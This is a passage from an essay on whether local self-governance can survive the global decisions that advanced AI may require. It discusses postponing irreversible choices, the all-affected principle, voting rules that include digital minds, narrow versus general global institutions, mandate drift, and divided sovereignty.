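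Communities that disagree about an irreversible step may still agree not to take it yet. The most ambitious proposal is the "long reflection", which Ord describes in *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill has also defended. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then take as long as it needed to think about what kind of future is best before doing anything that would settle the matter.

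Postponing a decision is easiest to defend when little is lost by waiting. Suppose some communities want to send self-copying probes to other galaxies and others object. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts roughly one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so reflecting for ten thousand years would mean losing about 0.0002 percent of them. If they launched the probes and later decided this was a mistake, they might be unable to recall them.

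Most AI decisions aren't like this. A delay of a few years could mean hundreds of millions of deaths if advanced AI would have cured ageing, as the calculation about the pace of AI development showed. A moratorium on digital minds gives people who oppose creating them everything they want while it lasts, and gives nothing to those who want to create happy ones. Delay is therefore also a choice that some communities will lose by. A fixed end date would make a delay easier to accept, because the losing side would know how much it was giving up.

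Robin Hanson has objected that a long reflection would need a world government strong enough to stop anyone from going ahead. Such a government might keep its power after the reflection ended, and could then block the options the reflection was meant to preserve. A pause limited to interstellar launches avoids much of this danger because enforcing it requires watching only a fairly small number of launch sites. Stopping all irreversible change would mean controlling most of what people do.

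Reflection may not bring people together either. Forethought compares people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but after a hundred miles, even slightly different directions could leave them far apart. Better AI advice should remove factual errors, which cause many moral disagreements. But many disagreements may survive that, as Leibo and colleagues argue, and some people won't want to follow their advisers' conclusions.

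Communities would be unwise to postpone a decision simply because everyone may agree later. A pause is more useful if people know what they expect to learn from it. For example, communities might pause a new training method for three years while researchers test whether it produces signs of distress. A pause fails if one community can secretly go ahead, or if waiting destroys the options it was meant to preserve.

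### Who should have a say?

If these methods fail, communities may have to vote on a common rule, which requires deciding who can vote. Voting on that question doesn't help, because people would first have to decide who could take part in that vote.

A popular answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to help make it. It seems to fit AI well. Australians, for example, would get a say in how OpenAI supervises agents that might get into their government's files.

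Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains how the philosopher Robert Goodin extended the principle much further in 2007. Suppose a community can either build a data centre, which would affect only A, or leave the land alone, which would affect only B. If only those affected by the actual decision may vote, nobody knows who the voters are until the vote is over. The obvious solution is to include everyone who could be affected by any possible decision. But the community could have spent the same money on almost anything, including help for people on the other side of the world. Goodin concluded that, at least in principle, virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. He granted that this was impractical, and wanted institutions to come as close to it as possible.

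This would be unacceptable to a localist, since even the decision about AI tutors would belong to the whole world. Lagerspetz points out that it also defeats the principle's purpose. People turned to the principle to decide where to draw boundaries between groups of voters, but on Goodin's reading it doesn't justify any.

Including people who have no stake in a vote can change its outcome, though Goodin thought it would do no harm. He expected that if a million voters had no stake in a question that mattered to a thousand others, the million should vote more or less at random and cancel one another out. But in a million random votes, the typical gap between the two sides is about a thousand. Even if all thousand affected people voted the same way, the others would outvote them about 16 percent of the time. If the thousand were split 600 to 400, the 600 would lose about 42 percent of the time.

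This problem would be solved if people with no stake didn't vote, but Lagerspetz notes that they may vote out of prejudice or because of preferences about how other people should live. For example, the devout man would vote to stop AI weddings a thousand miles away.

The principle also doesn't obviously support equal votes. If people get a vote because a decision affects them, perhaps those it affects more should get more votes. In local elections in Sweden and Finland, people once had between 1 and 100 votes depending on how much tax they paid, and supporters of such systems argued that richer people had more at stake. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* examines several ways of weighting votes. One gives people influence in proportion to their stake in each decision. Another gives everyone the same total influence and lets them spread it across the decisions they care about.

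Weighting votes by stake requires someone to measure the stakes first. Communities that disagree about whether a digital mind can suffer also disagree about whether it has a stake, so they would face the same dispute before anyone voted.

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin gives a more practical version of his view. Local governments would still decide local questions, and a new higher level of government would handle only matters that affect people across borders. Everyone affected would have one vote for its representatives. People's stakes in any one matter would differ, but he hopes the differences would roughly even out over many matters.

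This defence of equal votes creates a problem for localists, who would prefer global bodies with very narrow powers. If a body dealt only with digital minds, people's stakes might never even out across its decisions, because the same people would have the most to lose every time. Goodin's reasoning therefore supports a body with broad powers, which is harder to keep out of local affairs.

*Defining the demos* proposes forbidding communities to injure outsiders instead of giving outsiders a vote. The vote would expand only where injuries are unavoidable. This should appeal to a localist, since a town that couldn't lawfully release a pathogen wouldn't need to consult the whole world about its laboratories. But some authority would still have to decide what counts as an injury, which is what the two towns with the digital clerks dispute.

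Lagerspetz accepts the weaker principle that people significantly affected by a decision usually have a right to be heard. This could mean a right to information, consultation or appeal. It wouldn't give Australians a vote on American AI, but it would support a duty to tell them promptly when an AI agent has entered their files.

### One ban under five voting rules

Suppose five communities are voting on a ban on creating minds that suffer. The two large communities have 900 million people between them, and a majority in each opposes the ban because it might slow research. The three small ones have 100 million people in total, and a majority in each supports it. Across all five, 440 million people support the ban and 560 million oppose it. There are also a billion digital minds, of which 800 million support the ban.

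| Voting rule | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per community | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| One vote per human | 440 million | 560 million | Fails |
| Majority of communities and of humans | 3 communities, 44 percent of humans | 2 communities, 56 percent of humans | Fails |
| One vote per mind | 1,240 million | 760 million | Passes |
| One vote per mind, after a large community adds a billion minds that oppose the ban | 1,240 million | 1,760 million | Fails |

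Nobody changes their mind anywhere in the table, but the result changes three times.

Giving each community one vote protects small communities from large ones, but it lets communities with a tenth of the people decide for the rest. A vote for each human instead would treat people equally but ignore digital minds, which may have the most at stake. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like a human adult's, who seems to have the same interest in political participation as anyone else. She can't vote, and her makers keep her from developing political views, since these might annoy their customers.

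Counting every mind would include Emma, but the number of minds may be unclear. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes an AI that is one individual on Monday, divides into a thousand on Tuesday, and can merge at will, so the number of votes would depend on the day of the count. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if they have the same moral status as other minds. That would deal with the case in the last row of the table, provided the communities had banned mass production before the campaign began.

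A compromise could give each digital mind a fraction of a vote, but the choice of fraction would decide the result. With the original billion minds, the ban passes if a digital vote counts for more than a fifth of a human one. A community that puts the chance of digital consciousness at 60 percent might accept a fraction that large, while one that puts it at 5 percent probably wouldn't.

If a rule required a majority of both communities and humans, which seems a fair compromise between large and small communities, the outcome would depend on the existing law. A motion to ban the creation of suffering minds would fail, and so would a motion to permit it, because only two communities would support permission. When a choice is hard to reverse, there is a good argument for making caution the default, though that is itself a value judgement.

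None of these rules gives a vote to the minds the ban mainly concerns, because they don't exist yet. Guardians could speak for them, but communities would have to choose the guardians, who couldn't ask a mind that hasn't been created whether it would want to exist. A vote therefore seems a poor way to decide on basic protection against suffering. It would be better to set up that protection so that an ordinary majority can't remove it, as many constitutions do with the ban on torture, and vote on less basic matters such as wages or inspection costs.

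### Which method suits which problem

Moral trade suits ordinary spillovers between a few communities that can each offer something the others want. It works best when each community can check that the others comply, and none created the harm to get something in return for stopping it.

A conditional agreement is more promising for competition. A community that wants strict AI rules but fears losing its firms needs to know that enough others will adopt the rules at the same time, but it doesn't need anyone to change their values. Such an agreement could also help with common-pool resources if the members include most of those able to use them, since a rule for dividing asteroids would achieve little unless the countries that can reach them joined.

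Weakest-link problems are harder, because a conditional agreement may leave out the community that causes the danger. Members can offer it money or threaten to restrict trade with it. If neither works, they have to choose between tolerating the risk and imposing the rule by force. Agreement on the reasons for the rule would be especially valuable here, since a community that privately thinks a rule is pointless is more likely to be careless about it.

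Postponement works best for irreversible choices that can be delayed with little loss and are easy to monitor, such as interstellar launches. It works less well for open-weight releases, because any one developer could end the pause for everybody.

Digital minds that can neither influence the rules they live under nor leave can't trade, sign a treaty or, in most places, vote. Their best hope is probably an incompletely theorized agreement, in which humans support the same few protections for different reasons. One community may want to prevent suffering, and another may worry that cruelty corrupts the people who practise it. A sceptical community might join because the protections would burden it little and its neighbours care about them. Someone with access to the computers would still need to check that the owners kept the agreement.

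## Does so large a global agenda defeat localism?

The global agenda would need inspectors to check how owners treat their digital minds, and officials to visit laboratories, divide up asteroids, investigate covert persuasion and watch the largest training runs. All of them would have to answer to somebody. Together they look rather like a world government, and a critic could say that localists have ended up with what they wanted to avoid.

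The critic's argument goes as follows:

1. Localism is worth having only if communities decide the questions that matter most.
2. Digital minds, dangerous capabilities, space, persuasion and AI development contain much of what matters most.
3. Each of these five domains needs a common decision.
4. A body strong enough to enforce the common decisions could override communities on anything else.
5. So localism fails.

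The LessWrong critic of Alexander's Archipelago made a shorter version of this argument. In the longer version, the first complaint is that communities lose control of the largest questions, and the second is that they keep control of the smaller ones only as long as the central body lets them. A localist could concede the first and still dispute the second.

### Do only the largest questions matter?

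The share of value questions a community still decides is a bad measure of how much localism remains, because it gives the survival of civilization the same weight as the choice of a school tutor. A community that faces 1,000 questions and gives up 20 still decides 98 percent, even if those 20 are the most important.

Suppose local decisions determine 90 percent of how well people's daily lives go and 5 percent of how well the long-term future goes. For someone who cares only about daily life, communities decide 90 percent of what matters. For someone who gives daily life and the long-term future equal weight, communities decide about 48 percent. For someone who puts 99 percent of the weight on the future, because so many people might live in it, the share is about 6 percent. So whether localism leaves the important questions to communities is itself a value question, and monks, for example,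 may think that how they pray matters more than who owns the asteroid belt.

Even for people who care mostly about the future, the importance of a question is a poor guide to how much communities lose when they can't decide it locally. A global ban on engineered plagues might be the most important rule in the world, but communities would lose little by accepting it, since nearly all of them would have adopted one anyway. They would lose much more on questions that are both important and disputed, such as which digital minds count morally, how fast to develop AI and how to divide outer space.

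Smaller questions also matter when taken together. Muldoon points out that a minority with 30 percent of the vote may lose every time, instead of getting its way 30 percent of the time. If its members could live under their own rules on schooling, worship and work, they would regain control of a large part of their lives, even if the rest of the world outvoted them on asteroids. That control seems worth having, so the critic's opening premise is too strong.

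The premise that the five domains contain much of what matters most is more secure, but it depends on forecasts. If nobody ever creates a digital mind, or if mining asteroids stays uneconomic for centuries, the agenda will be much smaller. New technologies could make it larger.

### What has to be common and what can vary

The next table divides each domain using the rules that seemed justified when that domain came up. Readers who weigh the risks differently would move some entries.

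| Domain | Must be common | May vary | Who has to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Cheap protections against severe suffering, some inspection, a limit on votes and money gained by copying | Wages, property, marriage, local votes, whether to create such minds at all | At first, the few places with most of the data centres |
| Dangerous capabilities | A ban on weapons of mass destruction and on releasing tools that make them much easier to build | Stricter bans, penalties, methods of policing, spending on defence | Everyone |
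| Space and shared resources | A rule for dividing each resource and a way to enforce it | What each community does with its share | Everyone able to reach the resource and, in fairness, those who can't |
| Persuasion | A ban on covert campaigns abroad, private access to information about leaving | Advertising, canvassing by chatbots, choice of assistants | Everyone, though a partial ban on campaigns would still help |
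| AI development | Incident reports, limits on the most dangerous training, checks on compliance | Use of AI in courts, schools, offices and homes, a slower pace | Places with enough chips for the largest training runs |

The critic is right that each domain needs a common decision, but that decision usually covers only part of the domain. Most of the common rules are minimum standards, with space as the main exception.

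Communities could also share a goal and choose their own ways of reaching it. In *Cosmopolitanism*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge bases his conception of global justice on Article 28 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which entitles everyone to an international order that can fully realise their rights. The common goal would be secure access for every human being to whatever those rights protect. Liberal societies might provide it mostly through courts, and others through arrangements that suit their own cultures. For digital minds, one country might similarly license their builders while another sends inspectors to their owners.

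Deciding what belongs in the common column is harder than the table makes it look. Leibo and colleagues argue that people learn widely shared moral principles together with the customs of their own culture as they grow up, and can't reliably tell the two apart. People writing a minimum standard may therefore include local customs, sincerely believing that everyone shares them. A committee of people who regard deletion as death would probably forbid deletion and think the rule as obvious as a ban on torture. It would help to include some members who find it ridiculous to equate deletion with death, and to require more than a bare majority.

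A minimum standard can also settle the whole question for some communities. If a community is as sure as the Ohio bill's sponsor that machines feel nothing, even a protection for digital minds that is easy to provide contradicts its view of who counts, and remaining free to deny those minds wages would matter little to it.

### One authority or several

The critic's second complaint depends on what kind of body enforces the common rules. A general authority with its own army and taxes could also interfere in schools and marriages. Several separate bodies, each with one job, might find this much harder.

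*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a post on the blog unifixion, defends the second design. It argues that the more urgent a global problem is, the more reason people have to give the body that handles it the narrowest possible mandate. Its main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tries to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The post predicts that if activists used the agency to promote women's rights in Iran, the agency would lose its credibility and Iran would get nuclear weapons without becoming feminist.

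That prediction is plausible, but the IAEA's record also shows the drawback of a weak body. The agency has no troops and can only report violations to governments and the United Nations Security Council. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An agency like this poses no threat to anyone's school policy because it can't force a determined state to do anything.

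The jobs in the table need different amounts of power, which weakens an objection the critic could raise, that a global body will be either too weak to do its job or strong enough to take over. An incident-reporting office mainly needs staff whom governments trust. Members of a treaty on training could put pressure on outsiders by withholding chips, without giving any central body an army. Force seems hardest to avoid for dangerous capabilities, where one holdout could endanger everyone.

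Suppose, for illustration, that any global body has a 10 percent chance per century of being taken over by people who abuse it. With one general authority, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of everything. With five independent narrow bodies, the chance of losing at least one is 41 percent, but the chance of losing all five is only one in 100,000.

Five bodies are therefore safer only if the world can survive the loss of one. It could probably survive a corrupt registry of asteroid claims, but it might not survive the capture of a body that could switch off most AI hardware, like the one in Buterin's emergency proposal. That body's formal mandate would be narrow, but whoever controlled it would control nearly everything in an economy that ran on AI.

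Governments would also be tempted to save money by merging inspection bodies, since inspectors looking for mistreated digital minds and inspectors looking for dangerous training runs would visit the same data centres. But the merged team would know what almost every large computer in the world was doing. Localists might do better to pay for two teams and give neither the power to punish.

Separate bodies have drawbacks of their own. Narrow mandates can leave gaps, as when no agency had to consider what Starmind would do to the night sky. They also hinder moral trade, because a body that deals only with digital minds can't offer a reluctant country a better share of an asteroid. Some court or assembly would have to settle disputes between the bodies, and its powers would need limits too.

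### How narrow mandates widen

A body may also start with one job and gradually acquire others. The post on narrow mandates takes the American federal government as its warning. In the post's account, the founders wanted the government mainly for shared defence and economic integration, but Franklin Roosevelt used the Great Depression as a pretext to go far beyond that. (The post also blames this growth for seventy years of unbroken military failure, which overlooks the Gulf War of 1991.)

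The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) shows how that power expanded. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, grew more wheat than a federal quota allowed and used much of it on his own farm. The Supreme Court let the government penalise him because many farmers doing the same could together affect the national market. It was 1995 before the court again ruled that a federal law on private conduct exceeded the commerce power.

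The reasoning should worry localists because it starts from a real spillover. A global body responsible for dangerous training could use it to claim that a town's small tutoring models fall under its rules, since millions of such models together affect demand for chips.

Wider powers can also protect people whom their own communities mistreat. Leibo and colleagues cite the federal enforcement of school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) as a case in which coercion held a divided society together. Many white southerners saw the enforcement as an attack on local control of schools. A localist who approves of it has to accept that some interference with schools is justified, and so can't treat every widening of a mandate as a failure.

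The best evidence about international bodies comes from *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026). Liu collected 630,500 job advertisements that 234 organisations published between 2007 and 2024, because advertisements describe what staff will do. By this measure, the organisations' work often went well beyond their formal mandates. The World Health Organization, for example, took up climate finance, while UNESCO gave less attention to education although its formal mandate had not changed.

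A former senior leader of the International Monetary Fund told Liu that the Fund's mandate hadn't changed, but that its view of what was critical to the economy kept changing. A mandate to prevent AI catastrophes could expand just as easily, because schools, wages and newspapers all have some effect on how carefully a country handles AI.

Liu then tested when organisations expand. After the release of ChatGPT, some organisations whose core mandates didn't include AI began hiring people to work on it, but only if their most powerful member state had made AI a priority. Conversely, organisations dominated by the United States did less work on climate after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. In interviews, staff described senior officials who anticipated what the leading state wanted without waiting for orders.

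Liu's findings show that a written mandate is weak protection against drift. They don't show that narrow bodies acquire new ways to command anyone, because Liu measures the work these bodies do, not the power they hold. An economist at the Fund who studies climate change still can't close a coal plant. The findings also suggest that neglect may be as great a danger as expansion, since a body that protected digital minds might quietly stop looking for them once its main sponsor lost interest.

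The findings also undermine the calculation about five independent bodies. If one country were the main sponsor of all five, they would probably drift together, and the chance of losing them all could be much closer to 10 percent than to one in 100,000. Giving each body a different group of sponsors would help, but only if several countries were strong enough to be sponsors.

### Pogge on dividing sovereignty

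The critic also assumes, in the fourth premise, that someone must have final authority over everything. States claim this authority within their own territory, so moving it to a level above them would seem to create a world state. *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (Pogge, 1992) instead proposes spreading authority, along with people's loyalties, over several nested levels of territory, such as towns, provinces, countries and the world. Countries would give up some powers to the levels below them as well as above. Pogge expected this to improve the prospects for peace, reduce poverty and oppression, make the world more democratic and slow environmental damage.

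People who reject any world government often cite Immanuel Kant, who feared that it would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. John Rawls followed Kant on this point. Thomas Pogge replies that Kant was describing a monarchy created by conquest, and that in theory Kant preferred a republic of all nations to a league of independent ones. In *Europa y una federación global* (1997), Pogge traces Kant's difficulty to the mistaken belief that sovereignty can't be divided, and offers the European Union as an example of the middle course that Kant missed.

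Pogge thinks the United States and the EU have shown that dividing powers between levels of government is workable and no obstacle to stability or justice. That seems right for ordinary powers, such as roads or trade. But the American arrangement broke down in 1861, when southern states left to protect slavery, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. The states had been unable to live together while each decided for itself who counted as a person with rights, and disagreement about digital minds raises an uncomfortably similar question. The EU has been more peaceful, but it has no army, and a member that dislikes its rules can leave, as Britain did in 2020. A treaty on pathogens would give little protection to a country's neighbours if that country could leave whenever it liked.

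Divided sovereignty still weakens the critic's argument, because lower levels of government with their own courts, police and money can resist a central body that exceeds its powers. AI could remove that protection. If every town's police relied on AI from one supplier that the centre controlled, the towns would keep their legal powers but have little ability to use them against the centre.

### Four verdicts

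One possible verdict is that localism survives as the default rule. The post on narrow mandates compares localism to free speech. Americans accept a ban on publishing detailed instructions for a nuclear weapon without concluding that free speech has failed. Leibo and colleagues' idea of overlapping centres of authority seems close to this position. The last two columns of the table support this verdict, because they show that much can vary and that some rules need only a few members.

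But a default rule needs someone to deal with the exceptions. Leibo and colleagues accept that AI safety has a free-rider problem, in which everyone benefits from precautions that others take, and that solving it may require penalties for those who don't contribute. Overlapping centres of authority would struggle to penalise a powerful country. Local freedom can also harm people who never chose it. Muldoon argues that when residents sort themselves into separate towns or private clubs, people outside those groups may end up with less say and fewer places to move to.

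A stricter view is that localism survives only under a strong global authority. Alexander's islands have such an authority, a government with an army. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives this view some support. Pavel Dufek, in *Moral Cosmopolitanism*, criticises people who want ambitious global justice but hope to achieve it through dispersed institutions. He thinks their goals require a global body that can use force. The weakest-link calculations support the stricter view for pathogens, and the position of anyone trapped in an abusive community also supports it.

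The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reports the objections that nobody could establish a supreme authority over all states, that creating one might do more harm than good, and that it might be oppressive. A country with a long lead in AI might be able to impose a world government, and AI officials could apply its laws in places too remote for human ones. Both would make a world government more feasible and its possible abuses more frightening.

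Others think something would be lost under a global authority even if it governed well. Mikalsen (2019) draws on Kant to argue that state sovereignty is part of what it means to respect individuals, not just a useful tool that people could replace. If that is right, there is a reason against transferring any power from states to a global authority, though a treaty that states freely join would avoid much of the objection.

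A third verdict is that localism is defeated for the largest questions and intact for the rest. Pogge's proposal, Goodin's higher level of government for cross-border matters and Forethought's advice to avoid highly fragmented governance would all fit it. This verdict also fits the table best. Communities would lose the power to decide alone who counts as a victim, who gets the asteroids and how fast the most dangerous AI research goes, but they would keep most decisions about how to live. Still, "intact" is too optimistic, given how far American federal power spread from interstate trade.

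The most pessimistic answer is that no legitimate global authority is possible, so the strongest countries and companies will settle the global questions alone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel came close to this view in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), arguing that the most likely path to global justice begins with unjust and illegitimate global institutions that serve powerful states and that people could later contest and reform. Liu's evidence supports this answer more than any other, since even existing organisations follow their leading member. Pogge adds that when governments negotiate without an agreed standard of justice, the results reflect their unequal expertise and bargaining power, and poor people in particular tend to lose out.

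This does not show that legitimacy is impossible. The dissertation *Sovereignty and Global Justice* sets two conditions for a legitimate global order. People must be able to form a common will through proper deliberation, and they must willingly accept membership in the same political community. The dissertation holds that a modified version of Pogge's federation could meet both conditions. The second looks very demanding for a world government, but narrow treaties such as the Montreal Protocol require much less commitment.

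Waiting makes the bleak verdict more likely to come true, because the eventual leader will have less reason to accept fair rules once it knows it will win. The third verdict therefore seems to best describe what communities should aim for, and the fourth is a reasonable guess about what will happen if they don't agree in time.

### Would one global morality do better?

The size of the agenda counts against localism only if some alternative would make it smaller. The obvious alternative is for everyone to live by one morality. If the whole world agreed to maximise well-being, some disputes would disappear, but all five questions would remain. People still wouldn't know whether the ten thousand simulated clerks feel anything. They would still have to estimate how much a risky laboratory is worth, choose who gets an asteroid, decide whether AI may covertly persuade the remaining doubters, and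 set a pace for AI development.

More familiar global moralities would have trouble too. According to Pogge, moral cosmopolitans share a commitment to treating every human being as an ultimate unit of moral concern. That commitment leaves open whether a digital mind counts. If cosmopolitans replaced "human being" with "mind", they would have to settle the same dispute as the two towns.

A single morality would enlarge the global agenda. A world government with one morality would have to adopt a position on AI tutors, which would be unnecessary if communities chose their own school policies. It would also need positions on AI companions and on whether a court may let software draft its judgments, and it would have to deal with people who never accepted the morality. Leibo and colleagues warn that trying to find and apply one true set of values can become coercive, because it treats people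 who disagree as simply mistaken.

If a single worldwide morality were correct, and people knew it was correct, they could stop cruelty everywhere, including cruelty that a minimum standard would allow. This would be a real advantage over localism, under which a community may stay just above the minimum and still treat its digital minds badly. But if the single morality were wrong about those minds, it would spread the mistake everywhere, as any mistaken worldwide rule would.
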